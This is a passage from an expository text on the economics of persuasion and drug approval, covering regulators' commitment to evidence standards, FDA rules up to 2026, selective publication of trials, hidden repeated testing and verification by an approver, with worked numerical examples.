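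Under *no commitment*, the regulator can turn down a request and wait for more evidence. She does so at t, where her expected payoff from approval is zero, so she loses nothing by waiting. She settles on a standard above t, where the value of further evidence no longer outweighs the harm of delaying a drug that is probably good. The company now needs stronger evidence to get approval, so it gives up on drugs that it would have kept testing under informer authority.

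Under *evaluator commitment*, the regulator fixes the upper standard before research begins. She sets it lower than she would without commitment, though still above t when she wants research to take place. A small cut from the no-commitment standard barely reduces her payoff, because that standard was already the best for her given when the company gives up. But the cut also leads the company to persist for longer with drugs that have had poor results, and she doesn't pay for the extra research. Both sides are therefore better off than without commitment.

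Commitment here protects the company against a regulator who would ask for more evidence after seeing the results. In the example with free trials, it protected the regulator against her own willingness to accept less evidence. This is because in that example the company ran one trial and the regulator had to decide on its result, while here she can always wait.

The example in the table below uses a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, and its two higher approval standards are invented. The points at which the company gives up are its best replies in Henry and Ottaviani's model, calculated at one fixed research cost and without the model's discounting.

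| Rules | Company gives up at | Regulator approves at | Approvals per 100 drugs | False approvals | Good drugs abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer authority | 0.05 | 0.50 | 55.6 | 27.8 | 2.2 |
| Evaluator commitment | 0.13 | 0.90 | 22.1 | 2.2 | 10.1 |
| No commitment | 0.15 | 0.95 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 12.2 |

A standard of 0.9 leads to 12.3 mistakes per 100 drugs here, compared with 3.3 when trials were free. Most of the mistakes are good drugs that the company stopped testing.

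### When research is nearly free

As research costs and discounting shrink to zero, so does the company's lower standard. Under informer authority, its chance of approval then approaches p/t, the prosecutor's result. The prosecutor needed to choose his investigation freely and commit to it, while the company can only decide when to stop and does not commit to a stopping rule in advance. It reaches the same outcome because at every moment it still wants to follow its original plan. The rules do commit it in one way, since it cannot return with more evidence after a refusal.

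In the same limit, where research is free, a regulator who can commit demands certainty and gets it, so she makes no errors of either kind. A regulator who cannot commit also gets full information, because waiting costs her nothing. The power to ask for more evidence is therefore enough to get full information, with or without commitment.

Under these assumptions, informer authority is the worst of the three systems, because it lets through many bad drugs, while the other two let through none. Henry and Ottaviani show that research costs and delay can reverse the ranking. They measure welfare as the sum of the two sides' payoffs, less the cost of research. When research is costly, the company gives up too early under all three systems, because it ignores the regulator's benefit from finding a good drug. It gives up latest under informer authority, where approval is easiest to get.

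Research costs also affect how many false approvals are worth tolerating. The regulator ignores the company's research costs and its gain from approval, so she may require evidence that costs more than it is worth to the two of them together. Informer authority gives the highest total welfare when the research cost is above a certain level, or at any research cost if both sides discount the future heavily enough.

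This result depends on counting the company's gain as part of welfare, which not everyone would do for a drug that may not work. Also, if the company's gain is the price that patients pay, informer authority is better than evaluator commitment only when the price is above some level. A high price makes patients, or a regulator who considers only patients, reluctant to approve, so limiting their power to withhold approval is more useful.

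A regulator who counts everyone's payoffs, including the cost of research, may have the opposite problem. When the price is high, a company has reason to run trials that are worth more to it than to society. To discourage excessive testing, she should commit to a stricter standard than she would apply without commitment. If a drug looks poor enough at the start, she should block the research. Henry and Ottaviani compare this with the American rule that a company must submit early evidence, such as animal tests, before it tries a drug on people. Of 1,410 such applications in 2013, the American regulator put 8.9 percent on hold and later authorised half of those.

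### From 1906 to 1962

Henry and Ottaviani use the three systems to describe the history of American drug regulation. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 introduced federal penalties for adulterating or misbranding medicines, which helped make claims about their ingredients verifiable. Companies could still sell a drug whenever they liked. The American Medical Association had founded a council in 1905 that judged drugs on the evidence companies presented. The council could refuse to endorse a drug but could not demand more research, and doctors and patients had to decide on the evidence they were given, as under informer authority.

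In the 1930s about 106 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a toxic solvent. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug. The agency gradually gained the power to ask for more evidence, as the regulator can in the no-commitment case.

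The third change came in 1962, after thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada were linked to the drug thalidomide. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which gave the FDA authority to set standards for each stage of testing. Henry and Ottaviani treat the modern agency as committing to a standard before research starts, for example by defining the margin of error.

The model matches the system before 1938 only loosely, because it has a single approver who decides once, whereas many doctors and patients then made separate decisions about each drug. The welfare result also does not imply that the early system was better. Whether it was depends on research costs, prices and the harm from bad drugs in each period, none of which Henry and Ottaviani estimate.

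### A standard that falls with the evidence

Henry and Ottaviani's regulator commits to a fixed standard. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, shows that she can do better by promising to lower it if the evidence turns bad. In the illustration above, with a standard of 0.9, the company abandons the drug when its belief falls to 0.13. If she lowers the standard to 0.8 at that moment, the company will continue until its belief falls to about 0.10. She loses nothing, because the company was about to abandon the drug and she still benefits from an approval at 0.8.

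Under McClellan's best rule, the regulator lowers the approval standard gradually. She keeps it fixed until the company is about to quit. From then on, each time the evidence reaches a new low, she lowers the standard just enough to keep the company going. She never raises it again, even if the evidence improves. Once the evidence is bad enough, lowering the standard further would do more harm than the research is worth to her, and she lets the company abandon the drug.

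As a result, drugs approved after long testing are more likely to be bad than drugs approved quickly. Under a fixed standard, the length of testing would make no difference, because the regulator would have the same belief about the quality of every drug it approved.

Without a binding promise, the regulator might be tempted to raise the standard again once the results improved. McClellan finds that the same outcome can still arise in equilibrium when both sides have the same information.

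Commitment does matter when the company starts out knowing more than the regulator. She would like to set an easier standard for a company with good reason for optimism, but then every company would claim to be optimistic. In McClellan's solution, a company that reports good prospects gets a fast track with a low initial standard, but must meet a much higher one if its results fall below a set point. A company that exaggerates its prospects is likely to face the higher standard, so it gains less by lying. Companies that report poor prospects get the gradually falling standard. To stop them from claiming good prospects instead, the regulator may have to promise to approve some of their drugs at beliefs below her own threshold, a promise she would break if she could.

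A high cost of research can help the regulator when the company has private information, because it can deter companies with poor prospects from pretending their prospects are good. If both sides know the same things, a higher cost always hurts the regulator, because it makes it harder to keep the company doing research. McClellan suggests that this may be a reason to make companies, rather than the government, pay for trials.

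The FDA's practice resembles parts of this scheme. Companies can run another trial after one fails. If the second trial has the same pass mark as the first, the drug can win approval with less total evidence, because it starts from a worse position. The agency runs expedited programmes with lower standards of evidence, and a company can lose its place in them after disappointing results. In 2018, after many failed Alzheimer's trials, the FDA proposed dropping one of the criteria for success. McClellan concedes that this case involved many drugs, while the model has one. Regulators could also have changed the criterion because their view of the disease had changed, so the example is consistent with the theory but isn't a test of it.

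### Trials that the regulator partly fixes

Regulators often prescribe some of the tests and leave the company to design the others. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) studies this arrangement with free tests and an approver whose threshold is 0.5. In the basic case, the company designs the first phase, and the result determines which of two prescribed tests comes next.

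In one of their examples, the stricter prescribed test passes 80 percent of good drugs and 20 percent of bad ones, and the weaker test passes 70 percent of good drugs and 30 percent of bad ones. If the prior probability that a drug is good is 0.3, the company can get at most 45.6 percent of drugs approved, compared with 60 percent if it designed all the testing. Its best first phase sends 20 of every 100 drugs to the weaker test, 14 of them good. The first-phase evidence for these 20 is strong enough that the regulator will approve them even if they fail. The other 80, of which 16 are good, take the stricter test, and the regulator is just willing to approve the 25.6 that pass.

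The regulator now judges 78 drugs in 100 correctly, up from 70 when the company controls all the testing. She would judge 80 correctly if she dropped the company's phase and gave every drug the stricter test.

A prescribed test also fails to protect the regulator if the company can steer drugs around it. Su and his co-authors prove that if one of the two second-phase tests is uninformative, the company does as well as if there were no prescribed tests. It designs a first phase that sends all the good drugs to the uninformative test, along with as many bad ones as the regulator will tolerate. Only drugs that are certain to be bad face the informative test.

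### Approval before the final trial

A regulator can also help a company fund research by letting it sell its drug while the last trial is still running. The FDA introduced such conditional approval, which it calls accelerated approval, after HIV/AIDS activists protested in 1988. A company may sell the drug on the basis of short, fairly cheap phase II trials, but it must then confirm the benefit in longer, more expensive phase III trials.

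In *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, Xu, Lopomo and colleagues ask how a regulator should use this power when only the company knows what the final trial will cost. They compare it with leniency, which means committing to a final standard below the one she would choose after seeing the results. She commits to approving drugs that she would later want to reject, because otherwise nobody would test them. This is the opposite of the invented example at the start, where she committed to rejecting drugs that she would later want to approve.

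Leniency always does some harm, because some of the extra approvals go to drugs that are not worth having. Conditional approval does society no harm if the drug already looks good enough to sell. It also brings the company revenue immediately and raises later sales by letting doctors and patients get to know the drug.

When prices do not fall later, the regulator's best policy is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that sets how much of the market the company may serve during the trial and what result will earn final approval. Companies whose trial costs are low enough accept. If even the most expensive trial would be profitable without special incentives, she should offer no leniency and should grant conditional approval only to drugs that are promising in themselves. She should not try to induce trials of drugs with very poor prospects. The incentives are useful for drugs between these two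 extremes.

Xu and colleagues also estimate the value of the two tools. For one drug with a negative expected value before the final trial, their calibrated model gives the regulator a payoff of $187 million with neither tool, $231 million with leniency alone and $270 million with conditional approval alone. Adding leniency to conditional approval does not change the payoff to the nearest million. They multiply the $83 million gain from conditional approval by 79 drugs per decade to estimate a social value of more than $6 billion. This total is rough because it assumes that the gain for this one drug is typical. The comparison between the tools is more informative and strongly favours conditional approval, although leniency matters more for drugs with poorer prospects.

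Both tools let some ineffective drugs through. Xu and colleagues report that the FDA later withdrew 22 percent of the drugs it had conditionally approved between 2013 and 2017. They also cite a study of 46 uses of cancer drugs that moved from conditional to final approval. For 9 of them, the medical literature contained no statistically significant evidence of benefit. In their model, a regulator who never approved a bad drug would discourage too many trials, so neither figure is in itself a sign of failure.

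### The FDA's standard in 2026

American law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug works. For decades the FDA usually took this to mean two large late-stage trials, known as pivotal trials. As Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains, Congress changed the law in 1997 so that one such trial with confirmatory evidence could be enough, but the agency still normally asked for two. In February 2026 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial with confirmatory evidence was now the default.

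In June the agency set out the details in a revised draft guidance, the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A company with a single trial generally has two ways to meet the standard:

- It can add strong confirmatory evidence, usually from well-controlled trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs.
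- It can run one highly persuasive trial, with a clinically important outcome such as survival, and support it with evidence from the early phases of development.

The FDA may still recommend a second trial, for example if participants in the first did not represent the patients who would use the drug, or if there were too few of them to judge its safety. Companies can also choose to run more than one trial. The agency notes that two trials with different designs may be more convincing than two identical ones, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both.

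The change is smaller in practice than it sounds. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined all new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. Single trials were already usual for cancer and rare-disease drugs, so the new default will probably matter most for drugs that treat common diseases, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal.

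Makary and Prasad maintain that the FDA has not lowered its standard, and according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the agency believes that it may examine a single trial more closely than it examined each of two. Whether one trial is enough depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a trial succeeds for 90 percent of drugs that work and, at the usual significance level, for 2.5 percent of drugs that do not. If 30 in 100 drugs work, a success makes the regulator 94 percent sure that the drug works. If only 5 in 100 work, it makes her 65 percent sure, and she would need a second, independent success to be almost 99 percent sure.

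The FDA uses the same reasoning in the draft. It warns that when there is little prior reason to think a drug will work, a single trial at the usual significance level may not be enough, and that it may ask for a stricter level. The single-trial default therefore relies on the agency's judgement of the prior, which mattered less when the agency required two successful trials.

For life-threatening diseases with no good treatment, the FDA will accept more uncertainty. Its reasons are that rejecting or delaying an effective drug does harm and that many patients are willing to take the risk. In the model, approving a good drug is worth more to these patients, so the threshold t is lower. Leniency in Xu and colleagues' sense is instead meant to make companies willing to run the trial.

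The FDA's commitment is only partial. It advises companies to discuss their plans with it no later than the end of phase II, before the expensive trials begin. But it issued the June document as a draft for comment, and even a final version would not bind the agency. The FDA decides whether the evidence is sufficient only when it reviews the application, so a company that plans around the standard cannot be certain that the agency will apply it as expected.

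## The company that can hide its failed trials

So far, the regulator has seen the result of every trial. But a company may know more about its product than she does, or run trials in secret, and show her only what helps its case. Suppose it still cannot lie, so what it shows her is true but may be incomplete.

### Why silence can reveal everything

Suppose a company knows exactly how good its product is and can prove it. Quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and a buyer purchases more the better she expects the product to be. If no company reveals its quality, she expects 0.5. Every company above 0.5 would sell more by proving its quality, so it does. Only companies below 0.5 then stay silent, so she expects a quality of 0.25 from a silent one. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 then prove their quality too, and her expectation for the remaining silent ones falls to 0.125.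 This repeats until only a company with a quality of 0 has no reason to speak, so the buyer infers from silence that the quality is 0.

This is Grossman and Milgrom's unravelling argument. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that it works only if the buyer responds to every small improvement in her expectations. If she can only accept or reject, a company whose product she already accepts gains nothing by proving that it is better than the others.

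### A vague statement that wins approval

Suppose a regulator accepts a product if she expects its quality to be at least 0.6, and quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every company proves its exact quality, 40 percent win approval. If every company with a quality of 0.2 or more instead says only that its quality is "at least 0.2", 80 percent win approval, because these companies have an average quality of 0.6 and the regulator accepts them all. She rejects companies below 0.2, which cannot truthfully make the statement.

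Unravelling never starts, because a company whose product has a quality of 0.9 already gets approval and loses nothing by making the same statement as a company whose product has a quality of 0.3. Half of the accepted products have a quality below 0.6. If accepting a product is worth its quality minus 0.6 to the regulator, her losses on these products cancel out her gains on the rest, so she does no better than by rejecting everything.

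Being able to commit to a test in advance would not help the company, because the regulator would still accept at most 80 percent of products. Accepted products must have an average quality of at least 0.6, and the largest group that meets this requirement is the top 80 percent.

Titova and Zhang prove that this holds generally when the sender wants approval in every state, the receiver has two actions, and the state space is "rich", meaning that the state can vary continuously and no single value has positive probability. Some equilibrium with verifiable messages then gives the sender his full commitment payoff.

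Their proof has two requirements. The receiver must be willing to follow the sender's recommendations, and in every state the sender must do at least as well as he would by revealing that state. A sender's best committed test meets the first requirement by definition. With two actions, there is always a best test that also meets the second. It recommends approval in every good state, so a sender with a good case has nothing to gain by proving it. Because the state space is rich, the sender can divide the states into an "accept" group and a "reject" group and truthfully announce which group the state belongs to, so he does not need to randomise.

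The prosecutor does have to randomise, because his case has only two states. Suppose he already knows whether the defendant is guilty and can send any true message. The only message that would be true of both an innocent defendant and a guilty one is "guilty or innocent". If the judge convicted on that message, the prosecutor would send it about every innocent defendant, and the judge would then stop convicting on it. The prosecutor can therefore win convictions only against the 30 percent of defendants whose guilt he can prove.

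More detail about the cases brings the sender closer to 60 percent. Titova and Zhang show that, with a finite number of states, he loses at most the probability of one borderline state, the one where his best committed test would have randomised. If that state makes up 1 percent of cases, he loses less than one approval per hundred cases.

The detail need not matter in itself. Suppose 100 case files are numbered, the 30 guilty defendants are in files 1 to 30, and only the prosecutor can see the number on a file. If the defendant's file is one of the first 60, he truthfully says so. The judge knows that half of those defendants are guilty, so she convicts. Titova and Zhang add an irrelevant label like this to their model and find that, when there are two actions, the sender can always reach his commitment payoff in equilibrium. Numbered files are contrived, but real cases contain many facts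 that a sender can verify and that have no direct bearing on the decision.

When the receiver has more than two actions, a company might prefer to prove its quality rather than stay in a group that gets only a middling response. Kun Zhang's *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies a receiver who chooses among any finite number of actions based on expected quality between 0 and 1. It gives conditions under which the company has no such incentive to deviate from the best plan it could commit to.

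### When the approver assumes the worst

If the regulator is instead sceptical, she reads "at least 0.2" as exactly 0.2 and accepts only companies that prove a quality of at least 0.6. The approval rate falls from 80 percent to 40 percent, and every product she accepts is worth accepting.

Her suspicion is justified, given how companies respond to it. Every company with a quality of 0.6 or more will prove it, so a company that says only "at least 0.2" must have a quality below 0.6. She would not want to accept it even if she could change her mind. She therefore needs no binding promise to remain sceptical, whereas the regulator in the example with free trials needed one to maintain the standard of 0.9. Titova and Zhang note that Glazer and Rubinstein, and later Sher, reached a similar conclusion for senders who want the same action in every state. In those models, the receiver can do as well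 without commitment as with it.

But a trusting regulator's beliefs are also correct, given how companies respond to her. If she approves companies that report "at least 0.2", the best companies have no reason to say more, so the companies that make this statement have an average quality of 0.6. The same reasoning applies to any statement from "at least 0.2" to "at least 0.6", so the approval rate in equilibrium can be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

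Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, trace the problem of choosing among equilibria to how the receiver interprets messages that nobody sends. Most earlier work picks the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, but they argue that this can rest on an implausible interpretation. In their example, an incumbent politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would serve the voter better. He loses if he reveals what he knows, but if he keeps quiet, the voter's safest choice is to re-elect him. The voter could force him to talk by treating silence as evidence for, say, the left-wing challenger. However, her interpretation is arbitrary, because he has the same reason to keep quiet whichever challenger is better.

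They propose a test that rules out this equilibrium. An equilibrium fails the test if some group of sender types could announce a different plan that only they are able and willing to join, and all of them would gain once the receiver understood who had joined. Here, the incumbent can announce that he will stay silent whatever he knows, and both types gain.

Both equilibria in the regulator's case pass this test. When she insists on proof of 0.6, companies between 0.2 and 0.6 would like to bring back the vaguer statement, but they need the better companies to join them, and those companies already have approval. When she accepts the vaguer statement, the companies she rejects cannot form a group good enough for her to accept. The outcome therefore depends on what companies expect of her. A regulator known for treating gaps as bad news gets full disclosure, while one who has always accepted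 vague statements will probably go on receiving them. Laboratory experiments can measure how sceptical people actually are.

### Hidden repetition

A drug company usually doesn't know at first whether its drug works. It has to run trials to find out, and it may be able to repeat them in private until one succeeds.

Suppose that half of all products are good and the approver's threshold is three quarters. Every good product passes a certain test, and so does one bad product in three. If the company runs the test once in public, a pass raises the approver's belief to exactly three quarters, so she accepts two thirds of all products, the most that any test can achieve with this prior and threshold.

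Suppose the company runs the same test five times in secret and shows only a pass. A bad product fails all five times with probability (2/3)⁵, about 13 percent, so 87 percent of bad products can show a pass. An approver who thinks the company ran one test believes each product that shows a pass is 75 percent likely to be good, but the correct figure is about 54 percent. With a threshold of three quarters, one false approval loses her as much as three correct approvals gain. Per 100 products, she gains 50 from approving good ones and loses 130 from approving bad ones.

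An approver who knows about the five tries would reject every product that passes this test. The company can regain her approval by using a harder test that only 7.8 percent of bad products pass on each try. Over five tries, a third of bad products pass at least once, so a reported pass again means a 75 percent chance that the product is good.

| Testing | Bad products that can show a pass | Approvals per 100 products | Share of approved products that are good |
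|---|---|---|---|
| One public test | 33% | 66.7 | 75% |
| Five hidden tries at the same test, naive approver | 87% | 93.4 | 54% |
| Five hidden tries at a harder test, informed approver | 33% | 66.7 | 75% |

### How the company keeps its full payoff

Arieli and Stewart use the same prior and threshold in an example where the approver does not know how many tests the company could run. She sees a test and its result only if the company chooses to show them. After each test, there is a fixed probability r that the company cannot run another. If r is one half, the company can run two tests on average.

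In their equilibrium, all good products and a share r/(r + 2) of bad ones pass each test. When r is one half, that share is 20 percent. The company repeats the test as often as it can and shows a pass if it gets one. If the approver believed the company had run only one test, a pass would make her 83 percent sure that the product is good. But she knows that the company repeats the test and that a third of bad products will eventually pass, so a pass makes her only 75 percent sure. That is just enough for her to approve, and the company gets approval for two thirds of its products, as it would with full commitment.

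An easier test would give the company more passes, but the approver would see the test's design along with the result and reject despite the pass. The freedom to hide failures therefore doesn't change how often the company wins approval. The approver is no better or worse off either. She needs evidence that is stronger at face value, but she still gains nothing from it on average, because a pass leaves her indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

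Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender who wants the same action in every state can reach his commitment payoff in some equilibrium if he can run at least one test. This also holds if he runs his tests one after another and uses each result to choose the next.

The proviso matters for a yes-or-no decision. If there is some chance that the company cannot run any test, a company that shows no results may have a good product that it was unable to test. The approver still has to reject the product, because otherwise companies with failed tests would also stay silent. Some good products are therefore rejected, which never happens under full commitment. The loss is small if few companies are unable to test. If 5 percent are unable to, the others can still get two thirds of their products approved, so the overall approval rate falls from 66.7 percent to 63.3 percent.

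### When suspicion hurts the sender

Hidden tests need not reduce the prosecutor's convictions, but Dai and colleagues identify two conditions under which they prevent a sender from reaching his commitment payoff. First, the sender's best test must sometimes leave the receiver with what they call a "non-credible" belief, one at which the sender would prefer to reveal the state. Second, the receiver must be sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run.

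In one of their examples the receiver has three options. For a drug regulator, these could be rejection, approval for a restricted group of patients and approval for everyone, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the company. The regulator chooses restricted approval when she is at least a third sure that the drug works, and full approval when she is at least two thirds sure. Suppose that 20 drugs in 100 work. The company's best public test gives the same result for all 20 and for 40 that do not work. The regulator is then one third sure that each of these 60 drugs works, so she gives them all restricted approval. The company's average payoff per drug is 1.2, compared with 0.6 if it revealed everything.

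Now suppose that half of all companies can secretly run one more trial that reveals whether their drug works. If it does, the company shows the result and gets full approval. If it doesn't, the company says nothing and hopes to keep its restricted approval. Ten of the 20 good drugs therefore leave the group, and only 10 of the remaining 50 work. The regulator now believes each of these 50 drugs has a 20 percent chance of working, so it rejects them all.

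The company can change its tests in response, but it cannot recover all of its loss. Its best equilibrium payoff with these numbers is 1.05, by a formula in Dai and colleagues. Commitment would have given it a larger gain over full disclosure, and it loses a quarter of that gain. The loss would be largest, at a third of the gain, if two in three companies could run the extra trial.

The loss depends on the regulator's uncertainty about how many extra tests the company can run. If she knows that it can run exactly three, it can run three uninformative ones and show her all the results, which proves that it has hidden nothing. Dai and colleagues show that the company then gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

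For decisions with more than two options, this seems to contradict Arieli and Stewart, who find that such a sender can always reach his commitment payoff. The two papers differ in what they allow the receiver to believe when she sees something unexpected. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, she may reject a drug when she sees unexpected proof that it works, which deters the company from seeking that proof. Dai and colleagues require her to believe proof whenever she sees it, which is more plausible for a regulator. The difference does not matter in the yes-or-no case, because the best test already wins approval for every good product.

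Dai and colleagues show that if the receiver cannot rule out any number of extra tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals the state at once, because the receiver is sceptical and reads any unexpected evidence as the worst case consistent with it. The prosecutor then gets 30 percent of defendants convicted instead of 60 percent. The usual methods for choosing between equilibria do little to narrow the range, because the receiver's suspicions about hidden tests depend on the equilibrium itself.

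### Tests that cost money

Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, study a company that can run as many tests as it likes, paying for each one, and an approver who says yes or no. In their model, half of all products are good. The company cannot design its test, which gives the right answer with a fixed probability between one half and one, so good products sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes pass.

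If such tests are free, no amount of evidence can persuade the approver. The owner of a bad product can keep testing until it has as many passes as she asks for, so she learns nothing from them.

A cost per test makes the passes informative because it leads some companies to give up after failing. Each failure makes a company more pessimistic about its product and about passing the next test. Companies with bad products fail more often, so they give up more often, and a company that does produce the required passes is more likely to have a good product.

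Suppose a test is right seven times in eight and the approver must be at least 85 percent sure to approve. If approval is worth four times the cost of a test and one pass is enough, the company tests only once, because after a failure the next test has only a 22 percent chance of a pass, too low to justify its cost. A pass therefore makes the approver 87.5 percent sure. If approval is worth six times the cost, the company tries again after one failure, and a pass makes her only 81 percent sure. She then has to require two passes, which make her 95 percent sure.

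Evidence that is convincing from a sender with little at stake can thus fail to convince when it comes from one with a lot. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that this is why a small environmental group may be more persuasive than a large firm presenting the same facts.

Several standards can again be equilibria. When approval is worth four times the cost of a test, the approver could require either one passed test or two. If she requires one, she accepts 50 products in 100, and 87.5 percent of those are good. If she requires two, she accepts about 45, and 97 percent of those are good, while the share of rejected products that are good stays the same. She prefers to require two, and the company prefers one.

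Asking for more evidence stops working when the approver can read only a limited amount. A bad product needs eight tries on average to pass this test once, and 16 to pass twice. If she can consider at most two passes and approval is worth 16 times the cost of a test, even a company that is certain its product is bad will keep testing until it has both, so no evidence can persuade her. Felgenhauer and Schulte apply this to scientific journals, where computing has made it easy for researchers to try many versions of an analysis. They note that the average appendix in *Econometrica* grew from about 6 percent of a paper in 1985 to about 21 percent in 2009. This fits their prediction that editors will ask for more evidence as it becomes easier to produce, although appendices could have grown for other reasons.

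Strict rules about acceptable methods can help an approver with limited time, because they make it harder for researchers to find favourable results. She may also be right to distrust a new method, even a better one, because it gives researchers another way to search for the result they want.

The approver does better when the company can design its tests. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, find that in this case private testing leads to fewer approvals and better information than public testing. They also find that the approver's decisions improve as the company's stakes rise.

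Suppose, for simplicity, that every good product passes the company's test, so a failure proves that the product is bad. If a bad product passes with probability x, the company will try again after a failure whenever x times the value of approval exceeds the cost of a test. It would then keep testing until it passed, and a pass would mean nothing. To be believed, the company has to choose a test that bad products pass so rarely that trying again is not worthwhile. If approval is worth ten times the cost of a test, x can be at most 10 percent, and a pass makes the approver at least 91 percent sure that the product is good, compared with 75 percent under the public test. She now gains from the evidence because the company's temptation to hide failures forces it to use a harder test.

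This advantage may also give her a reason to examine the evidence more closely. In Felgenhauer (2017), *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, the approver must pay to check how the company designed its test. Persuasion fails under public testing if the company can choose any design, but it is possible under private testing. The judge's situation suggests why. She gains nothing from the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, so she would not pay to check it, and a prosecutor who expects no check can run a worthless investigation.

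### The missing antidepressant trials

The FDA sees drug trials that never reach a medical journal, so its records make it possible to count what companies leave out. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about them. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues judged to convey a positive result, and 3 were published as not positive.

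A doctor who read the journals would have found that 94 percent of the published trials were positive, while the FDA counted 51 percent of all the trials as positive. The drugs' average effect was about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

The approver here is the doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug, not the FDA. Unravelling should have protected her if she had known about every trial and treated each missing one as a failure. But she usually could not tell an unpublished trial from one that never took place. If she took the journals at face value, she was like the naive approver facing five hidden tries. Turner and colleagues showed how misleading the literature was, but they did not measure what doctors believed, so their study does not show how many were misled.

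The 11 trials that appeared in a misleading form do not fit any of these models, which all assume that the sender can hide a result but not misreport it. Journals presented 48 trials as positive, including these 11, but the FDA agreed with only the other 37. Even a reader who allowed perfectly for missing trials would therefore have had to doubt roughly a quarter of the positive results she saw.

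In 2022, Turner and colleagues published an update covering 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others. The drugs still looked better in the journals than in the FDA's data, but the gap was about half as large as before. Trial registration rules had become stricter in the meantime, although comparing two groups of drugs cannot show that the rules caused the improvement.

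Dai and colleagues cite two well-known cases in which companies held back evidence of harm. Legal filings revealed that GSK had concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers. Merck delayed releasing data from trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

The Vioxx trials took place after the drug was on sale. A company that already has approval has an incentive to delay disclosing a bad result for as long as it can. Models with a single decision leave out such delays, but while a delay lasts, it has the same effect on doctors and patients as concealment.

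### Registration and reporting laws

Congress ordered a public register of drug trials in 1997, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. A 2007 law required the sponsors of most trials beyond the earliest phase to post their results there, normally within a year of completing the trial. Companies had objected that publishing trial designs and results would help their competitors. According to the newsletter article *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, the government decided that the interests of patients in trials outweighed this concern.

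Readers can see from a trial register how many trials there were, even if it contains no results. If a result is missing, sceptical readers can treat that as bad news, which gives the company a reason to publish. A duty to report results does not depend on readers being sceptical.

A register mainly helps readers who used to take the published evidence at face value. In the example with five hidden tries, a naive approver who learns about all five will no longer accept products that are only 54 percent likely to be good. A rational approver had already allowed for the hidden tries, so she gains nothing if the company still designs the tests. The company may even benefit, because once everyone knows the number of trials, it can prove that it has hidden nothing.

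All this depends on sponsors obeying the rules. Dai and colleagues cite a study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) of 4,209 trials that were due to report results in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9 percent reported within the one-year limit, and about 64 percent had reported by the time of the count. Companies complied more often than universities and other sponsors outside industry and government.

Such widespread delay weakens what a sceptical reader can infer from silence. Suppose that half of all trials succeed, and that sponsors withhold every failure but also neglect to report 40 percent of their successes. Of 100 trials, 70 results are then missing, and 20 of those are successes. A missing result still suggests failure but no longer proves it. The same is true when some companies cannot run a test, because silence then also has an innocent explanation. Stricter enforcement would therefore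 both add missing results and make any remaining silence stronger evidence of failure.

For decades, the FDA kept its letters rejecting a drug confidential unless it later approved the drug, and would not even confirm that an application existed. In September 2025, it released 89 of these letters, including some about drugs it had still not approved. *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* reports that the law firm Covington and Burling has since petitioned the agency, on behalf of an anonymous company, to stop releasing them. The firm argues that the letters give competitors a "roadmap", and asks that companies be allowed to propose redactions and challenge a release in court before the agency publishes a letter.

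## The reviewer who can check some of the evidence

An approver who suspects that a sender has arranged the evidence to suit himself can check some of it herself. If he does not expect the check, it can only help her. But a sender who knows about the check will design his test to allow for it, and then it may not help her at all.

### A tool that finds some of the flaws

In a hypothetical software project, a maintainer decides which changes go into the program. A contributor sends her 100 proposed changes, of which 60 are sound and 40 are flawed, so the prior p is 0.6. Approving a flawed change hurts her nine times as much as approving a sound one helps her, so her threshold t is 0.9. The contributor designs the test that every change goes through and reports the results honestly.

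If the maintainer does no checking, the contributor gets 0.6/0.9, or 66.7 percent, of his changes approved. Out of 100 changes, his best test passes all 60 sound ones and one in six of the 40 flawed ones, so she approves about 6.7 flawed changes. Counting each sound approval as 1 and each false one as −9, she gains 60 and loses 60.

The maintainer now gets a free tool that finds the flaw in half of all flawed changes and otherwise reports nothing. If the contributor keeps his old test, the tool catches half of the 6.7 flawed changes that pass. She approves the other 3.3 and has a net gain of 30.

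However, a pass followed by a clean check now makes her about 95 percent sure that a change is sound. She needs only 90 percent, so the contributor can make his test easier. He lets one in three flawed changes pass, or 13.3 in all, and the tool catches half of them. She approves the other 6.7, the same number as before she had the tool, so her gain is back to zero.

The same reasoning works for a tool that catches flaws with any probability d. If a flawed change passes the sender's test with probability x, it gets past both the test and the tool with probability x(1 − d). He keeps this product at its old level by setting

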